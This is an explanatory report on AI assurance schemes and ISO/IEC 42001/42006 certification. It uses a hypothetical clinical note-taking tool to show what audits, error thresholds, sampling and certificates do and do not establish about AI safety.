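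IEEE gives examples of use but no total. It reports that the City of Vienna had one of its programs certified. Buyers have reason to look closely at the logo, because IEEE now also licenses assessors to mark products as "Assessed with CertifAIEd AI Ethics", and these products have not necessarily gone on to full certification.

The AI Verify framework belongs to the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It has 11 principles and 106 process checks, including 17 on safety, 15 on transparency, six on fairness and one on explainability. The foundation also offers technical testing tools. Companies can apply the framework themselves, and the foundation recommends it to external auditors who want to validate a client's practices.

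AI Verify does not give a pass or fail grade, as Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that covers the framework, confirms. A company that completes the checks gets a summary report that it can show to others. An "AI Verify report" from the supplier of the notes tool would therefore not be a certificate, and a hospital would need to ask whether anyone outside the supplier had checked the answers.

The framework dates from May 2022, and the AI Verify Foundation extended it to generative AI in May 2025. The foundation consulted companies including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines in developing it, but does not say how many use it. In early 2025 the foundation also ran a pilot, described in its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, that paired organisations using generative AI applications with specialist testing firms. It counts more than 30 organisations and over 100 individuals as participants.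 Their participation is evidence of interest in outside testing, but little can be inferred from it about how many companies use the 106 checks.

AIUC-1 is the most test-heavy of the three. Its owner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that launched it in 2025 for AI agents, meaning systems that can take actions as well as produce text. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Six of them call for outside testing at least every three months:

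- attempts to manipulate the system with hostile inputs
- harmful outputs, such as biased or deceptive ones
- outputs outside the system's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the company has listed in its own classification of risks
- hallucinations, meaning made-up content
- unauthorised actions through connected software

For AIUC-1, external auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing both. AIUC also accredits the auditors, as Zeltser points out, so no national accreditation body has to approve them. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits of operational controls for AIUC-1, but BSI's UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover those audits.

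AIUC-1's requirements are more specific about how to test than about what counts as passing. For hallucinations, the company must appoint a qualified assessor, test every quarter, and document the scope, the results and any fixes, but there is no maximum hallucination rate. Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the standard produces pass and fail rates. ElevenLabs published the article, which doesn't give the company's own rate. A buyer could ask for the full audit report, which, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, includes the evaluation results.

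Uptake of AIUC-1 is growing, though AIUC's filing contains no count of certificates and most of the evidence comes from companies advertising their own. The automation company UiPath announced its certification in *AIUC-1 certification*, and Harvey, which makes legal AI, has also announced one. The accounting-software company BlackLine followed in November 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The accounting firm Sensiba became a fully accredited assessor the same month (Sensiba, 2026).

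The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has given the scheme some credibility. It announced a joint offering with AIUC in October, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

AIUC-1 fits the notes tool imperfectly. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the supplier to decide what to submit. A tool that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy clearly takes actions, but it is unclear whether one that only drafts text counts as an agent. The hallucination tests should catch a record of an examination that never took place, but the quarterly tests may not check for omissions, such as a missing allergy, unless the supplier has included omissions in its own list of risks. A hospital should therefore ask to see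 that list early on.

| Standard or scheme | What it would examine in the notes tool or its supplier | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the supplier assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects faults | Whether the drafts match the recordings |
| NIST framework | Much the same, against outcomes that auditor and client have to interpret | Whether the results are good enough |
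| ISO/IEC 42005 | How the supplier assessed the effects of wrong notes | Harms that the assessment failed to predict |
| Scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 | Whatever the scheme specifies, which could include errors per 500 drafts | Untested versions and hospital set-ups |
| ISAE 3000 | A defined claim, such as time saved per doctor | Anything the supplier did not claim |
| CertifAIEd | The supplier's evidence on transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Errors that the supplier's evidence does not reveal |
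| AI Verify | Documents behind 106 process checks, plus optional technical tests | Everything not written down, if nobody runs the tests |
| AIUC-1 | Controls, invented content, data leaks and unauthorised actions | Omissions, unless the supplier lists them as a risk |

### Why so few standards set a number

None of the named standards in the table limits how many notes may contain an error. AIUC-1 gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of a change large enough to need formal approval. A tool could score poorly from the start and stay at that level without triggering that requirement.

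The main reason these standards don't set a maximum error rate is that most of them cover many kinds of AI. An error rate that is tolerable in software that suggests films would be alarming in software that records drug doses. Even for one product, the measured rate depends on the test. A medical note-taking tool may make few errors in quiet, scripted consultations and many more on a busy ward, and the rate also depends on whether the tester counts a misspelt street name as an error. A committee would have to agree on the test recordings and the definition of an error before it could set a limit. Models also change faster than standards do, so a limit that was demanding when the committee adopted it could soon be trivial to meet.

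These are good arguments for setting numerical limits separately for each use, and the British government takes roughly this approach to its own systems. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for its departments, is "a common foundation, not a fixed prescription", and recommends testing in proportion to a system's impact. AIUC likewise urged the Financial Stability Board to avoid "universal numerical thresholds" for deciding which AI uses matter most to a bank. AIUC wasn't discussing error limits, but the same objection applies to a single error limit for all AI.

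The case for thresholds is that somebody always sets one, even if only by deciding to release the product. If the standard lets the supplier set the limit, the supplier can choose one that its product already meets. Two certified notes tools could then have very different error rates, and a hospital couldn't tell from the certificates. A small practice probably has nobody who could set its own limit.

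A threshold can also lead suppliers to tune their products to the test, or to stop improving them once they pass. An overall error limit of 1% counts a wrong appointment time the same as a missing penicillin allergy, and it can hide a much higher error rate for patients who speak through an interpreter. A useful limit would need to separate errors by severity and patient group, which multiplies the testing required.

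Testing for rare errors requires large samples. Suppose a scheme allowed the tool to omit a stated allergy in at most one in 1,000 consultations where the patient states one. A tester who checks 500 randomly chosen consultations of this kind and finds no omissions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, six times the limit. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such consultations with no omissions. If patients mention an allergy in one consultation in ten, the tester would need around 30,000 recordings to find that many. A scheme that sets a strict limit but no minimum sample size could therefore pass a tool on very weak evidence.

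A general standard can handle this by requiring the organisation to set a limit before testing, justify it and record the result against it. AIUC recommended a similar approach to the Financial Stability Board, in which the test report records the acceptance criteria and findings, and the bank, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An auditor can check all of that without a universal numerical limit. An organisation can still choose a lenient limit, but anyone who can read the report will be able to see it.

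Numerical limits make more sense in a scheme for a narrow type of product. A scheme for note-taking tools in general practice could specify the types of consultation, how errors are graded and the sample size, then set a low limit for dangerous errors and a higher one for trivial errors. Doctors and patients would need a say in those limits, since they bear the consequences.

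## How does certification under ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 work?

A company that wants its AI management system certified must meet ISO/IEC 42001. Its certifier must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006, a supplement to that standard published in July 2025.

ISO sells the text for 159 Swiss francs, but a hospital can read most of it elsewhere. NABCB's checklist for certifiers in India reproduces most clauses of both standards. It omits the annexes on audit time and certificate wording, which appear in the Japanese Standards Association's (JSA) draft of *JIS Q 42006*, the Japanese edition. Japan adopted the final version on 20 August 2026, with the same technical content as the international standard, according to JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026). A European edition is also being prepared, and the public comment period for CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026)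 ended on 10 October.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The mandatory requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security have the same clause structure, so a supplier already certified to either standard has done some of the preparation. A company with neither certificate may lack regular reviews and formal risk management, and may need more time to prepare, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*.

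| Clause | What the organisation must do | What an auditor might look at in the supplier of the notes tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role in relation to AI, whose needs matter, and the scope of the management system | A scope document that covers the notes tool and mentions doctors and patients |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | The name of the person who can stop a release |
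| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess impacts, set objectives | The entry for omitted allergies in the risk register |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and control documents | Training records of the people who check test drafts |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and after significant changes | A new impact assessment after a switch to another language model |
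| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Error reports over the past year, and minutes of the meeting that discussed them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | The history of one fault, from complaint to fix |

The *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a guide from the training company GSDC, describes the evidence auditors typically sample. For clause 4, this is an analysis of the organisation's context, a register of stakeholders and a scope document. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts more than 20 mandatory documents in total.

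Clause 6 requires both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. The risk assessment considers what could prevent the organisation from meeting its own AI objectives. For example, the notes supplier might record the risk that the company behind its language model changes the model without warning, so that drafts get worse and hospitals cancel their contracts. The impact assessment considers how people could be affected when customers use the system as intended or misuse it in ways the organisation can foresee, such as signing drafts without reading them.

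The organisation must consider the results of its impact assessment in its risk assessment. Otherwise, a supplier could document serious harm to patients in one file and rate the same problem as a small commercial risk in another. An auditor can check for this mismatch by choosing one harm from the impact assessment and looking for it in the risk register.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

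Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls (measures that deal with risks) in nine areas, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes. The areas are AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relationships with suppliers and customers. Under one control, the organisation defines how it verifies and validates an AI system. Under another, it gives outsiders a way to report harmful effects.

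An organisation decides which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares its selection with the 38 controls in Annex A to make sure it hasn't overlooked anything. It does not have to adopt all 38, and it can add controls of its own. The statement of applicability records these decisions, with a reason for including or leaving out each control.

Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and apply different controls. The guidance on audit time in JSA's edition covers the case of a client whose statement has no controls for system development. Omitting those controls could be reasonable for a hospital that only uses the notes tool, but hardly for the company that builds it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of the statement it is based on. The certificate does not give the reasons for omitting controls, so a hospital has to ask the supplier for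 the statement.

The organisation also proposes the scope of its management system, which can be a single department, according to the AIQI Consortium. But ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The notes supplier could probably exclude its payroll office, but it would find it harder to justify excluding its help desk, where hospitals report wrong drafts.

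Systems outside the scope can still matter to the audit. If the supplier runs the tool on another company's servers or shares a database with a partner, the certifier must ensure that the supplier's risk assessment covers those connections. By the same reasoning, if the supplier rents a language model, the certifier should expect it to have considered what happens when the model fails or changes, though the certifier does not have to audit the model's developer.

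### What the certifier may not do

A certifier that helps build a management system and then audits it is checking its own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already forbids certifiers from offering management-system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that a certifier may not give its ISO/IEC 42001 clients consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. Under this rule, a certifier also cannot act as a client's external data protection officer.

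A certifier also may not carry out internal audits for a client it is going to certify, and NABCB's checklist includes a warning against getting round this by calling the work an "inspection" or "assessment". Under the general standard, a certifier that has done internal audits for a client can reduce the threat to its impartiality by waiting at least two years before certifying that client's management system. A similar two-year gap applies to individuals who have advised the client on its management system and to clients that took advice from a consultancy related to the certifier.

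A certifier's staff may still teach public courses if they stick to generic, publicly available information, but not courses tailored to a client. They may visit a client before the audit to settle the audit's scope and check that the client is ready. During the audit, they may point out an opportunity for improvement as long as they don't recommend a specific solution. For example, an auditor could tell the notes supplier that its process for handling error reports is slow, but not which software to buy to speed it up.

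ISO/IEC 42006 also bans outsourcing, which the general standard permits under conditions. A certifier cannot have another firm audit the notes supplier and then issue the certificate itself. The ban keeps responsibility for the audit with one organisation, but that organisation can still hire individual auditors and technical experts under contract, because the general standard does not count this as outsourcing.

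Certifiers must also have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss and is in proportion to the turnover of the clients they audit. According to a note in the standard, this is not product liability cover. It concerns damage from a breach of organisational duties when a client fails to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification. A patient harmed because an allergy was left out could therefore not assume that the certifier's policy would pay.

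### Who may audit

NABCB's checklist sets out the minimum that each auditor must have:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit
- experience of auditing management systems within the past five years, amounting to at least ten audit days or three complete audits, under the supervision of a more experienced auditor
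- current knowledge of AI and auditing, kept up through professional development and further audits

The audit experience must include at least one initial or recertification audit and one surveillance audit. These do not have to concern AI; audits of quality or information security also count. The standard does not define what counts as the year "related to AI systems". A year spent building language models would clearly qualify, and a year spent writing AI policies for a bank might too.

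These minimums are modest, so much depends on what auditors must know. Every auditor needs to understand AI, management systems, audit principles and the client's business sector. Knowledge of machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment can be spread across the team. The team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. For the notes supplier, the certifier should look for people who know language processing and health care.

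If no auditor knows enough about clinical notes, the certifier can bring in a doctor as a technical expert. The doctor may advise but not act as an auditor, and must be accompanied by one. The two standards are hard to reconcile on how to count the doctor's time. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an expert's hours do not count towards the length of the audit, but the audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 relate to both the audit team and any technical experts on site. A client therefore has reason to ask whether the doctor's time is added to the auditors' time or deducted from it.

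Team leaders need more experience. They must have actively participated in every stage of at least three management-system audits, under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people met that condition when the standard was new, so a transitional rule accepts three ISO/IEC 27001 audits in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The rule applies for up to two years after the year of publication. JSA's edition counts the period from 2026, so it lasts until the end of 2027.

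Until then, the person leading the notes supplier's audit may have learned to lead audits entirely in information security. They will probably be good at checking access rights and incident logs but may be less practised at judging whether an impact assessment has missed a group of patients. A hospital can ask the supplier who led its audit and how many ISO/IEC 42001 audits that person had done.

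People who review the audit report or handle appeals must meet the same minimum requirements. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge if someone else has reviewed the report.

### From application to certificate

The notes supplier first tells the certifier what it wants certified, where it works, which processes it outsources, and whether a consultant has helped it. The certifier checks whether it is competent to do the audit, and can decline if it explains why. If it accepts, the two sign a legally enforceable agreement. The supplier may object to a particular auditor, for example one who used to work for a competitor.

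The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and decide whether the supplier is ready for stage 2. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* lists what its auditors usually review, including the AI policy and objectives, the scope, the selection of controls, the statement of applicability and legal requirements. LRQA's auditors then write a report that grades any problems by severity and draw up a detailed plan for stage 2. The supplier gets time to fix the problems, and the certifier can postpone or cancel stage 2 if they are serious.

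Stage 2 tests whether the system works in practice and whether the supplier follows its own policies and procedures. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. Suppose the supplier's procedure gives an in-house doctor five days to review each report of a wrong dose. An auditor picks 20 reports and finds that three went unreviewed for a month. The auditor must record this as a nonconformity against a specific requirement, along with the evidence, and may not downgrade it to an opportunity for improvement. The supplier is responsible for finding the cause and proposing a remedy.

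A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Three late reviews would probably be minor. If the doctor had left six months earlier and nobody had reviewed any reports since, the nonconformity would be major. The certifier can issue the certificate once it has accepted the supplier's plan for correcting a minor nonconformity, but for a major one it must first verify that the supplier has made the correction. If it cannot verify this within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

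The auditors recommend whether to grant the certificate, but people who took no part in the audit decide. This separation helps keep the auditors' friendship with the client, or their wish to return the next year, from influencing the decision. The decision starts a three-year cycle, and the certificate can be valid for no more than three years.

The AIQI Consortium considers that a new organisation can be certified before it is fully operational if it has policies and procedures and can produce evidence of them. But ISO/IEC 42006 also requires auditors to determine whether the management system has achieved its objectives, which is difficult when the company is new. A notes supplier with no customers could show that it has a procedure for complaints, but not that the procedure works. A hospital that sees a certificate issued in a supplier's first months in business should ask what the auditors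 were able to observe.

### When the client withholds code or data

Before the audit, the certifier must ask the supplier whether it will withhold any relevant information as confidential or sensitive. ISO/IEC 42006 mentions source code, raw data and records of how controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without the material. If it cannot, it must tell the supplier that the audit will not take place until they agree on access. The agreement between them must include safeguards for trade secrets and other protected information.

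The supplier can therefore refuse to show its source code and still get a certificate. That is often reasonable, since an auditor can learn from the release records whether someone tested and approved each new version. Auditors may find it harder to do without raw data. If the supplier withholds every recording and every draft, they can read its error reports but cannot check them against the underlying material. They could ask to view a few examples on the supplier's premises or to work with versions that do not identify patients.

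The standard does not list the material an auditor must see, so two certifiers could reasonably disagree about the same refusal to share material, and a supplier might prefer the more lenient one. The procedure also relies on the supplier to declare what it is withholding. If the auditors find during the audit that the available evidence is not enough to meet their objectives, they must report this to the client, and the certifier can change the scope or end the audit.

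A buyer may never find out about any of this. The model certificate in JSA's edition has no field for withheld information, and certifiers must keep most of what they learn about a client confidential. The natural place to look is the audit report, which the certifier gives to the supplier and which a hospital will normally need the supplier's consent to read.

### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how certifiers calculate audit time. They start with the client's role and the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. They measure the time in auditor days of eight hours, so two auditors working for three days use six auditor days.

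The accounting firm Sensiba publishes the first part of the table in English, for up to 175 people. Its figures match those in JSA's edition. These are the rows for small organisations:

| People involved in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 16–25 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

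Suppose 20 people at the notes supplier work on the tool, and the supplier develops it, sells it and uses AI in its own work. It has several roles, so the starting figure is 9.5 days. The certifier must then consider how many regulatory frameworks apply, how many AI systems are in scope and how many serve high-risk or sensitive purposes, how many third-party contracts the supplier has, and which controls it has added to those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001.

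JSA's edition includes two optional methods for turning these factors into days. One adds a fixed amount for each. If the supplier operates under two regulatory frameworks, has eight third-party contracts and has added two controls, the calculation is:

- 9.5 days from the table
- plus 1.0 for the second regulatory framework
- plus 0.3 for the three contracts beyond the five that the table already covers
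- plus 0.2 for the two extra controls

The total is 11.0 days. Health is a sensitive purpose, but in the worked examples a single sensitive purpose adds no time. At least 70% of the total, here 7.7 days, should normally go on the audit itself rather than on planning and writing up. The certifier can do this part remotely if it has analysed the risks of doing so.

The other method scores the business and its AI systems, then adjusts the starting figure by a percentage. The notes supplier would score high on business factors if it works in a regulated sector and has added controls. It would score medium on AI factors because it has one AI system, with a sensitive purpose and heavy dependence on an outside language model. Together, these scores add 10% to 50%, giving roughly 10.5 to 14.3 days. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, also certifies companies and uses similar percentages. It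 promises to explain the calculation to each client. A supplier comparing quotations could ask for that explanation, since an offer may be cheap because it includes fewer days.

The client's role can matter more than any of these adjustments. Schellman, an audit firm, describes an AI producer as an organisation that designs and trains models. By that definition, a supplier that rents its language model could present itself as only a provider and start from 4.5 days, less than half of 9.5. Sensiba defines a producer more broadly, as an organisation responsible for designing, developing, testing and deploying products that use AI, so the same supplier would also be a producer.

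The two published accounts also differ on whom to count. Sensiba tells clients to include third-party vendors. A note in JSA's edition includes employees and contract staff who must follow the management system, but excludes external service providers. A supplier that followed Sensiba's advice could fall in a higher row of the table and pay for more days than the standard requires.

The table does not account for how many people the AI affects. The starting figure for the notes supplier's 20 employees would be the same even if they produced drafts for thousands of doctors. In one of JSA's examples, a company uses a system to track the working hours and efficiency of all 10,500 employees, but only 427 people are involved in the AI life cycle, and the audit takes 12 days. A five-person medical device developer gets 10.3 days, largely because it works under three regulatory frameworks and its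 AI is complex. The certifier can add time for a system with far-reaching effects on people, but must judge how much to add.

### Surveillance and recertification

Auditors carry out a surveillance audit in each of the two years after certification, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. They must look at the supplier's internal audits and management reviews, its handling of complaints, its progress on earlier nonconformities, and any changes to the organisation or the system. They do not have to cover the whole management system each time. Surveillance should take about a third as long each year as the initial audit did, or 3.7 days for the notes supplier, and longer if a lot has changed.

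The supplier must also report certain changes without waiting for the next visit. Examples in the general standard include new owners, a different scope and major changes to the management system or its processes. A new language model is not among them, even though it could alter every draft the tool writes. The list is not exhaustive, so the certifier's agreement with the supplier can also require reports of model changes, and a hospital can ask whether it does.

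If the management system covers AI that is high-risk or serves a sensitive purpose such as health, ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier to agree with the client on extra surveillance tied to the client's own monitoring. They can choose measurements that would lead to an additional audit. For the notes tool, one such measurement could be the share of drafts in which doctors correct a drug or a dose. If that share jumped after an update, the certifier would have to assess whether it needed to investigate further.

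This rule can apply to the notes tool even if the tool is outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, because it can still serve a health purpose under ISO/IEC 42006. The rule's effect depends on the measurements, which the certifier and its client choose together. A supplier has an incentive to favor thresholds that it will rarely reach.

Recertification takes place in the third year, before the certificate expires. The auditors assess the whole management system and how it has performed since the last full audit. They should spend at least two-thirds of the time an initial audit would take at that point, which is about 7.3 days for an unchanged notes supplier. If the supplier has changed a great deal, the auditors may need to repeat stage 1. If a major nonconformity is still unresolved on the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The certifier can restore it within six months once the remaining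 work is complete. After six months, the supplier needs at least another stage 2 audit.

### Complaints, suspension and withdrawal

A hospital that keeps finding invented examinations in its notes can complain to the certifier as well as to the supplier. The certifier must consider whether the complaint shows a weakness in the supplier's management system, and must pass any valid complaint on to the supplier. Whoever decides on the complaint, or approves the decision, must not have been previously involved in the matter. Where possible, the certifier should acknowledge the complaint, report on progress and tell the hospital the result.

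The certifier can visit the supplier at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint. It would examine the management system, not whether a particular draft was wrong. A useful complaint therefore includes evidence about the supplier's conduct, such as the dates on which the hospital reported the same fault and got no reply. The certifier, the supplier and the hospital decide together whether to make the complaint and its outcome public.

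A supplier that disagrees with the certifier can appeal. The people who handle the appeal must not have done the audit or made the certification decision.

The certifier must suspend a certificate if the supplier seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow surveillance or recertification audits at the required frequency. A supplier can also request suspension. The certificate is invalid during suspension, which usually lasts no more than six months. If the supplier resolves the problem, the certifier restores the certificate. Otherwise, the certifier withdraws it or removes the failing part of the business from its scope.

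Nobody has to tell the supplier's customers that a certificate has been suspended, and a PDF on the supplier's website could date from before the suspension. A hospital can ask the certifier, which must disclose on request whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, except in rare cases where the supplier has asked for limits, for example on security grounds. The hospital should check with the certifier when it buys the tool and again at each renewal.

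### What the certificate says, and what it does not authorise

The model certificate in JSA's edition lists the certified organisation, its sites, the scope and the version of the statement of applicability. It also gives the date of the last on-site audit, the deadline for the first surveillance audit and the expiry date. For the notes tool, the scope is the first thing to check. A scope of "Development and support of clinical documentation software" would cover the team that builds the tool, while "Corporate use of AI" might cover only the chatbots that the supplier's own staff use.

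ISO/IEC 42006 also requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The general standard likewise forbids putting the certifier's mark on products or their packaging, or using it in any way that people could take to mean that a product conforms. The notes supplier may write on its website that a named certifier has certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001, but it may not call the product an "ISO 42001-certified notes tool" or show the mark on the screen where doctors read their drafts.

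The certifier has to act against misleading claims. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publish the offence or go to court. Surveillance audits check how the client uses the mark, but a false claim made between audits could go undetected for months unless a competitor or customer reports it.

The certificate does not prove legal compliance. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains a note that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Auditors must still determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations, and the audit team must know the laws that apply to AI. At the notes supplier, they would check whether someone keeps track of data-protection law and whether the supplier acts on changes. They would not rule on whether the supplier had a legal basis for using last year's recordings to improve its model. A hospital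 that needs that answer has to get it from a lawyer or the data-protection authority.

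## Does a management-system certificate show that the AI itself is safe?

No. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a certifier found a working system for managing AI risks in some part of an organisation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what such a certificate would prove for a hypothetical company called TechMed, and concludes that it would not establish that any particular AI system is "safe, lawful or fair". A buyer might still reason that a well-run supplier probably makes a better product. For the notes tool, this inference depends on five assumptions:

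1. The certified part of the company includes the people who build and maintain the tool.
2. The records and interviews that the auditors sampled are typical of the rest.
3. The supplier's objectives cover the errors that harm patients, and are demanding enough.
4. Following the process leads to accurate drafts.
5. The version in use today came out of the process that the auditors examined.

### Where the inference can fail

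Organisations have chosen very different scopes for their certificates. TÜV Rheinland (2026) certified the Japanese company Uniadex for developing, delivering and operating one internal application, "Support GAI Chat". *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介* (Fushida, 2026) reports that the IT company NTT DATA chose LITRON, a generative AI assistant that it sells. The certificate published by the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) covers its use of AI in consulting, in internal processes and to support software development. A scope like Auditdata's need not cover AI features in the software that a company sells.

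A certificate can also belong to another company in the supply chain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds one that covers four named services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. If the notes supplier built its tool on Transcribe, it could truthfully say that its transcription came from a certified provider. The certificate would cover how AWS manages Transcribe, but not what the supplier's language model does with the transcript.

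Sampling limits what auditors can find even within the right scope. Suppose the notes supplier mishandled 5% of its complaints. An auditor who picks 20 complaint files at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the mishandled ones. If the supplier mishandled 2%, the chance rises to 67%.

A larger sample would not reveal errors that nobody reported. If the tool left an allergy out of 100 notes last month and doctors noticed and reported five, the complaint log would contain five entries. The auditor might find that the supplier dealt with all five promptly and conclude that the complaints process worked well, but this part of the audit would not cover the other 95 notes. AWS reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended "with no findings". This is good news about the management system, but a customer cannot use it to work out how many words Transcribe gets wrong.

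The supplier also sets its own objectives. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to context, contract or law. The notes supplier might set a target that doctors report errors in fewer than 1% of drafts, then meet it because doctors have stopped checking.

Drafts may be inaccurate even if the objective is demanding and everyone follows the process. The supplier could test its tool thoroughly, discover that it confuses two drug names in noisy rooms, fail to fix the problem, record the remaining risk as accepted, and still conform to the standard. A competitor with disorganized paperwork might have a more accurate tool because it rents a better language model.

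*CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a way to address this gap for AI that controls physical machines. The method leaves the ordinary audit result unchanged and adds a separate diagnosis of the system itself. One demonstration applies it retrospectively to the Cruise robotaxi incident of October 2023, in which a driverless car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 two months after the incident, so Cruise could not have been certified to it at the time. The demonstration can illustrate what a conformity audit alone would leave out, but it does not test whether certification prevents accidents.

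The product can also change after the auditors leave. Auditdata's certifier made its decision on 9 April 2026, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. If a notes supplier on the same timetable updated its language model every month, it would release about a dozen versions between visits. The auditors could later check how the supplier had approved some of them, but doctors would already have used them all. The extra surveillance that ISO/IEC 42006 requires for health uses could shorten this gap.

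### How many organisations are certified?

Probably few organisations hold an AI management-system certificate yet, though there is no reliable public total. Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) said in January that it was among the first 100 organisations certified worldwide. In April, BSI (2026) wrote that "only a small number of organizations" had been certified. Both companies have a reason to make the certificate sound exclusive, and many more organisations may have obtained one since.

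The established standards have far more certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the annual count of certificates, lists 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among its 16 standards. The same summary gives 837,978 certificates for ISO 9001 in 2023, and the 76% rise in one year probably has more to do with how the data were collected than with new certificates.

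The next edition, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), covers accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025, so any figure from it would omit unaccredited certificates and those issued in 2026.

More certifiers are entering the market. Japan's accreditation body, ISMS-AC, had accredited two for ISO/IEC 42001, according to its annual plan, *2026 年度事業計画* (2026). JASANZ, which accredits certifiers in Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four by September, according to techpartner.news' *A Good Certification Group becomes accredited body for AI management standard* (2026). Some of these six may also hold a British or American accreditation, so adding them to the eight certifiers counted earlier could count some twice.

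Surveys of interest produce much higher figures. BSI reports that 26% of organisations say they are taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. Those steps can be as small as buying a copy of the standard and holding one meeting, so the figure is a poor guide to how many organisations will ever be audited.

### What older standards can tell us

No published study appears to link ISO/IEC 42001 certification to fewer incidents or better-performing AI. The standard is three years old, few organisations have been certified for long, and AI suppliers rarely publish comparable error rates. The best available evidence comes from older management-system standards, which rely on the same kind of audit but concern very different products.

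*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with a matched control group, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

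These results are encouraging for a company considering ISO 9001, but they provide little evidence about its customers' safety. Levine and Toffel studied outcomes for employers and employees, not defects in the companies' products. Sales could have grown because large customers insisted on the certificate, even if the products stayed the same. The result most closely related to safety is the slight fall in injuries among workers.

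The research on ISO 14001 is more useful here because outsiders can measure pollution. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined whether the standard works despite what they consider weak monitoring and sanctions. They studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for the facilities' past emissions and compliance. Their *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, which covered about 3,700 facilities, also found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

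Other researchers are less optimistic. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* describes the literature as divided, with Potoski and Prakash on the favourable side. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what people did. Each organisation had adapted the standard to its own objectives and constraints. Nine cases are too few to show how common the gap is, but they show how a company can keep its certificate while daily work changes little.

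The quality of implementation may explain part of the disagreement. In one comparison, facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Certified facilities that implemented it poorly did not differ significantly from uncertified ones, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how well a facility implemented the standard.

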